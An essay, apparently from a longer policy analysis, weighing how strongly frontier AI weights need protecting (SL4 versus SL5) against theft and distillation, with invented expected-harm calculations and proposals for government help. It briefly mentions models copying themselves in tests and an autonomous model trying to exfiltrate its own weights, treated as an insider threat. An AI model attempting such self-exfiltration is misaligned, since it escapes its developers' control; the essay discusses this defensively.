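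How much the harm would grow is uncertain. If extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips, a thief with a tenth of the victim's compute would gain very little from a stolen AI researcher. The weights also lose value with age, since comparable open-weight models have been arriving within four to ten months. A thief would have to use that time to build something better. Self-copying agents could multiply faster, but small models spread most easily, and open-weight models have already copied themselves in tests.

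Even if the weights were protected, a state with enough chips could steal the training methods and build its own model. The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues therefore covers research, software, the data that goes into a model, and the model's answers.

### An example with invented numbers

The expected harm from theft is the chance that someone steals the model, times the chance that the thief has enough compute to use it, times the harm if both happen. The figures in this example are invented to show how the three factors interact.

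Suppose a state has a 50% chance of stealing a model within two years and a 95% chance of having enough compute, and it would cause 100 units of harm. A criminal group has a 5% chance of stealing the model and a 60% chance of finding enough compute. It would cause 10 units of harm, because it would use the model for hacking and fraud.

With compute controls, the chance of having enough compute falls to 90% for the state and 20% for the group. With better security, the chance of theft falls to 20% for the state and 1% for the group.

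| Measures | Expected harm from the state | Expected harm from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5 | 0.05 × 0.60 × 10 = 0.30 |
| Compute controls | 0.50 × 0.90 × 100 = 45.0 | 0.05 × 0.20 × 10 = 0.10 |
| Better security | 0.20 × 0.95 × 100 = 19.0 | 0.01 × 0.60 × 10 = 0.06 |
| Both | 0.20 × 0.90 × 100 = 18.0 | 0.01 × 0.20 × 10 = 0.02 |

Compute controls remove two thirds of the expected harm from the group but only about 5% of the expected harm from the state. Better security removes 80% of the harm from the group and 60% of the harm from the state.

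The example understates the value of compute controls because it treats "enough compute" as a yes-or-no matter. A state with fewer chips would run a smaller and slower research programme. If the controls also halved the harm the state could do, the expected harm from the state would fall to 22.5, almost as low as with better security alone. Using both would reduce it to 9. Chip controls can therefore be valuable against a state even when they can't stop it from running the model.

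The figures for the group also assume that it has to steal the model on its own. If the state leaked or sold one in ten of the models it stole, the group's chance of getting the weights would rise from 5% to about 10%. Security against states would then also protect against some criminals.

The result is different for a model that helps with known biological weapons. Suppose a state gains so little from the model that it adds only 5 units of harm. The expected harm is then 0.50 × 0.95 × 5, or about 2.4. A terrorist group might do 1,000 units of harm, but has only a 5% chance of producing the weapon even with the model's help, so its expected harm is 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 2.5. Preventing theft by the group alone would remove about half of the total expected harm, without the costly measures aimed at states.

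The ranking depends on how much harm a state would do with each model. If the weapons model also let a state do 100 units of harm, it would rank slightly above the AI researcher. Nobody has measured these quantities, and people will disagree about what counts as harm. A Chinese official wouldn't regard faster Chinese research as a harm, and some outsiders might prefer two leading powers to one.

### Is compute easier to guard than a pathogen?

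One objection is that if compute is the better barrier, models that depend on it might need less weight security than models that help with biology. Nobody can make advanced accelerators without a handful of suppliers, whereas someone can grow a large stock of a pathogen from a tiny sample.

The argument that thieves would still need computing power is persuasive for a gang that wants to automate AI research. The gang would struggle to rent 10,000 accelerators unnoticed, so SL3 might well be enough against it. But the same gang could run about 20 agents on 16 rented H200s, and a state may already own all the chips it needs. The barrier also weakens as training methods improve.

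### Would the victim stay ahead?

A developer with ten times the thief's chips would still do about ten times as much research with the same model. On this view, a theft is damaging but not disastrous, because the victim can use its stronger models to defend everyone else.

Having a stronger model doesn't automatically protect anyone, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. A theft could also make the victim less careful. *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could worsen an AI race. A company six months ahead can spend a month testing a dangerous model, but it may feel unable to if a rival has just caught up.

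### Would rivals catch up anyway?

*AI Security Priorities* also warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. Most recent estimates of the lead are much shorter. The Cipher Brief put China's lag at seven to ten months, and the gap between open and closed models is similar or smaller. If a thief gains only four months, spending billions to prevent the theft looks less attractive.

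But a four-month lag may matter more once AI speeds up research. At twice the usual pace, four months would bring eight months of ordinary progress, and a thief who stole each new model could gain that much repeatedly. The lag is short partly because rivals copy the leaders, so we can't infer from it how quickly rivals would catch up if the leaders were better protected.

The objection is harder to answer for autonomous agents. If anyone can soon download a model that hacks or spreads as well as the stolen one, SL5 delays the threat by only a few months. Defenders could use that time to repair their systems, but they would have to get a lot done to justify the cost of SL5.

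### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, without stealing the weights. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes four ways to use the stronger model:

- It writes examples for the weaker model to learn from.
- It reveals its step-by-step reasoning, which developers often try to hide.
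- It removes errors and poor material from training data.
- It grades the weaker model's attempts at difficult tasks.

Grading could be especially useful for training an AI researcher, because it takes a very capable model to judge complex work, such as whether another model has correctly translated a large program into another programming language.

According to CNAS, Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. A third of those tokens would be 8 to 21 times as many as DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune its R1 model on worked solutions.

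The campaigns are also hard to shut down. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

MeriTalk reports that a joint advisory by NSA, CISA and the FBI in September 2026 lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets of distillation campaigns. According to CyberScoop, the agencies inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

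It is much less clear how much distillation has helped. CNAS says a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues instead that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help. This is good evidence that it helps, but it doesn't show how much. A White House memo from April, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), said only that the resulting models "appear to match" American ones.

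Developers can't treat everyone who distils a model as a thief. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that AI companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash series, and that academics distil models for research.

Distillation weakens the case for spending heavily on weight security, because a rival may get part of what it wants from an ordinary account. But the developer sees every question the rival asks and can close its accounts, which it couldn't do to a thief who had the weights. The rival also needs chips to train on the answers and then run its new model, which is why CNAS wants to keep the chip controls. American data centres generate the answers, though, so the rival saves its own chips for other work.

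A developer can prevent outsiders from distilling its best automated researcher by not selling access to it. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies that approach full automation to earn more from using their models internally than from serving customers. But a company may still want the revenue. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after rating it Critical for hacking. If a developer sold an automated researcher to the public, rivals could still use it and learn from its answers, even if its weights were perfectly secure.

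### What SL5 would mean in practice

Security also slows research. Some experts RAND consulted about protecting weights wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about research methods also disagreed about whether strong security is worth its cost, but most on both sides accepted that it is needed and would be expensive. At the highest level of security, measures include travel restrictions and on-site housing.

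The first draft of the SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, describes the burden more concretely for one of its primary use cases, a company approaching fully automated AI research. The company would do its research on a network with no outside connection and keep the weights in even more isolated "enclaves". Only tested and signed code could run inside an enclave, and nobody could program there interactively. Physical limits on outgoing data are meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails.

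An automated researcher could still work under these rules. The model would run inside an enclave, while the experiments it designed would run on confined machines elsewhere in the isolated network, without full human review of their code. Large training runs would be harder, because each enclave has to fit in one facility and data transfers above the limit have to be made on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, but speculate that a company could carry updates between sites once a day.

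Suppose a company leads its rival by six months, and security slows its research by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out the lead, the slowdown might be worth accepting once security lowers the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points (1.2 divided by 6). These figures are also invented, and the calculation leaves out any harm the thief might do.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants the United States to develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them, so that preparation doesn't slow anyone's research. Thiergart's task force likewise wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. But six months is a long time at the present pace of AI progress, so a company that waited until its model could automate research might lose the weights before the switch was complete.

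### Can anyone reach SL5?

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach, and Nevo later wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against the most capable states. He estimated that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a lot for a security programme, but Anthropic's compute spending is already on that scale.

Time is a bigger problem than money. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated essay, put most developers at SL2 or SL3 and estimated that SL5 might take five years of research and development. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. According to MATS, a research training programme, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. Even if the work stays on schedule, it may finish after the first superhuman AI researcher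 arrives, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027.

Some of the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. The standard requires accelerators that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or can physically reach the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to resist physical attacks. Chip makers take years to develop new security features.

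Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites from state attackers. No one has a reliable way to find malicious material planted in training data.

People disagree about whether top-tier weight security is possible even in principle. In an online discussion of a plan for AI safety, one participant called for "state-proof" security once AI had made AI research ten times faster, meaning that one of China's top few cyber operations would have an 80–90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, didn't think any measures could protect a file in regular use that well. He also predicted that companies would reject the isolation and supply-chain rules, adopt something weaker and call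 it equivalent.

The sceptic is probably right to worry about weak substitutes, since companies choose their own measures and outsiders can rarely inspect them. His technical claim is harder to judge, because nobody has run a complete SL5 facility and the states best able to test one keep their methods secret. But SL5 can be worth having even if some attacks would still succeed. In the invented example, reducing a state's chance of stealing the weights from 50% to 20% removed most of the expected harm.

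If theft remains likely even at SL5, the sceptic would put more effort into limiting the damage afterwards. That is reasonable if the stolen model is used for hacking, because owners can repair their systems. If another state uses it for AI research in its own data centre, the sceptic would have to rely on chip shortages, negotiation or the victim's lead. The other option is not to build the model until somebody can protect it.

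### SL4 or SL5?

The argument supports SL5 for a model that can fully automate AI research. A state that thought such a model could transform its position would have good reason to make stealing it a top priority. Even RAND's upper bound for such an operation, $1 billion, is small compared with what leading developers spend on compute. A developer that chose SL4 would be assuming that no state would give the theft that priority.

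SL4 would still be a large improvement on SL3, because a state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations and give up another important target. It would also have to involve more people, any of whom might make a mistake. Since SL5 isn't available, developers could build towards SL4 now, before the harder problems are solved.

The choice is less clear for partial automation. The participant who wanted state-proof security distinguished a tenfold speed-up in AI progress from a tenfold increase in research labour. He thought that more labour alone might matter less if something else, such as compute, were limiting progress, but he still leaned towards SL5. Cotra roughly estimates that AI may already have multiplied research labour at Anthropic about tenfold while the overall pace of progress only doubled. SL4 seems a defensible minimum for such a model. Google's level 3 makes sense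 only if the thief would be held back without the developer's people and software.

Autonomous action by itself makes a weaker case. A state could use stolen agents for espionage, but it would gain mainly from their hacking ability, and victims can fix some of the flaws the agents exploit. It would have little reason to release agents it couldn't control. A criminal might release them, but SL3 should stop most criminals from stealing the weights.

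Another reason to protect an autonomous model is that it might try to copy its own weights out. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat and say that the defences overlap substantially with those against states. For instance, a limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or a model is sending the file. The first draft has no measures specifically for a disobedient model.

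### What government help would add

War on the Rocks (2025) summarises the argument that security can be left to the companies because they already have strong incentives to keep their models from China. Nevo replies that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and can't spend heavily on security without falling behind competitors that don't. Both problems are likely to be greatest for automated research, where the public danger is large and a few months' delay could hurt a company badly.

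Just Security reports that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure the most advanced models. This help could include vetting staff, which would address one of the gaps in the SL5 standard. But thieves can still target companies that decline it.

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published on 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further, arguing that Washington must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. If the government accepted that responsibility, a developer could no longer choose weaker protection simply because its competitors had.

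*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in mid-November, proposes a way to enforce common standards. Federal agencies would define levels of hazard and the safeguards each one requires, much as they do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check compliance. This could keep each company from waiting for the others to adopt SL4. However, the framework lists only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as hazards, so agencies might have to add automated AI research or broaden one of those categories to include it.

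Government agencies could also supply things that companies can't easily buy. Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, says American counterintelligence has to follow strategic technology into private companies because Chinese spies will target it there. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to attack the companies' defences every three months, using methods that commercial testers can't reproduce. He also proposes small secure facilities that could run models but not train them from scratch. One of these could house a model whose dangerous abilities were discovered only after training, but the facility might be too small to run the thousands of agents and experiments that make an automated researcher valuable.

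Closer government involvement also has risks. According to Just Security, officials had considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the leading models before the industry objected. Such a ban would remove some possible spies, but also many of the researchers the companies depend on. Government-owned data centres would also give officials more control over the most capable models. Congress would need to decide who could use those models, and for what, before the companies moved them there.
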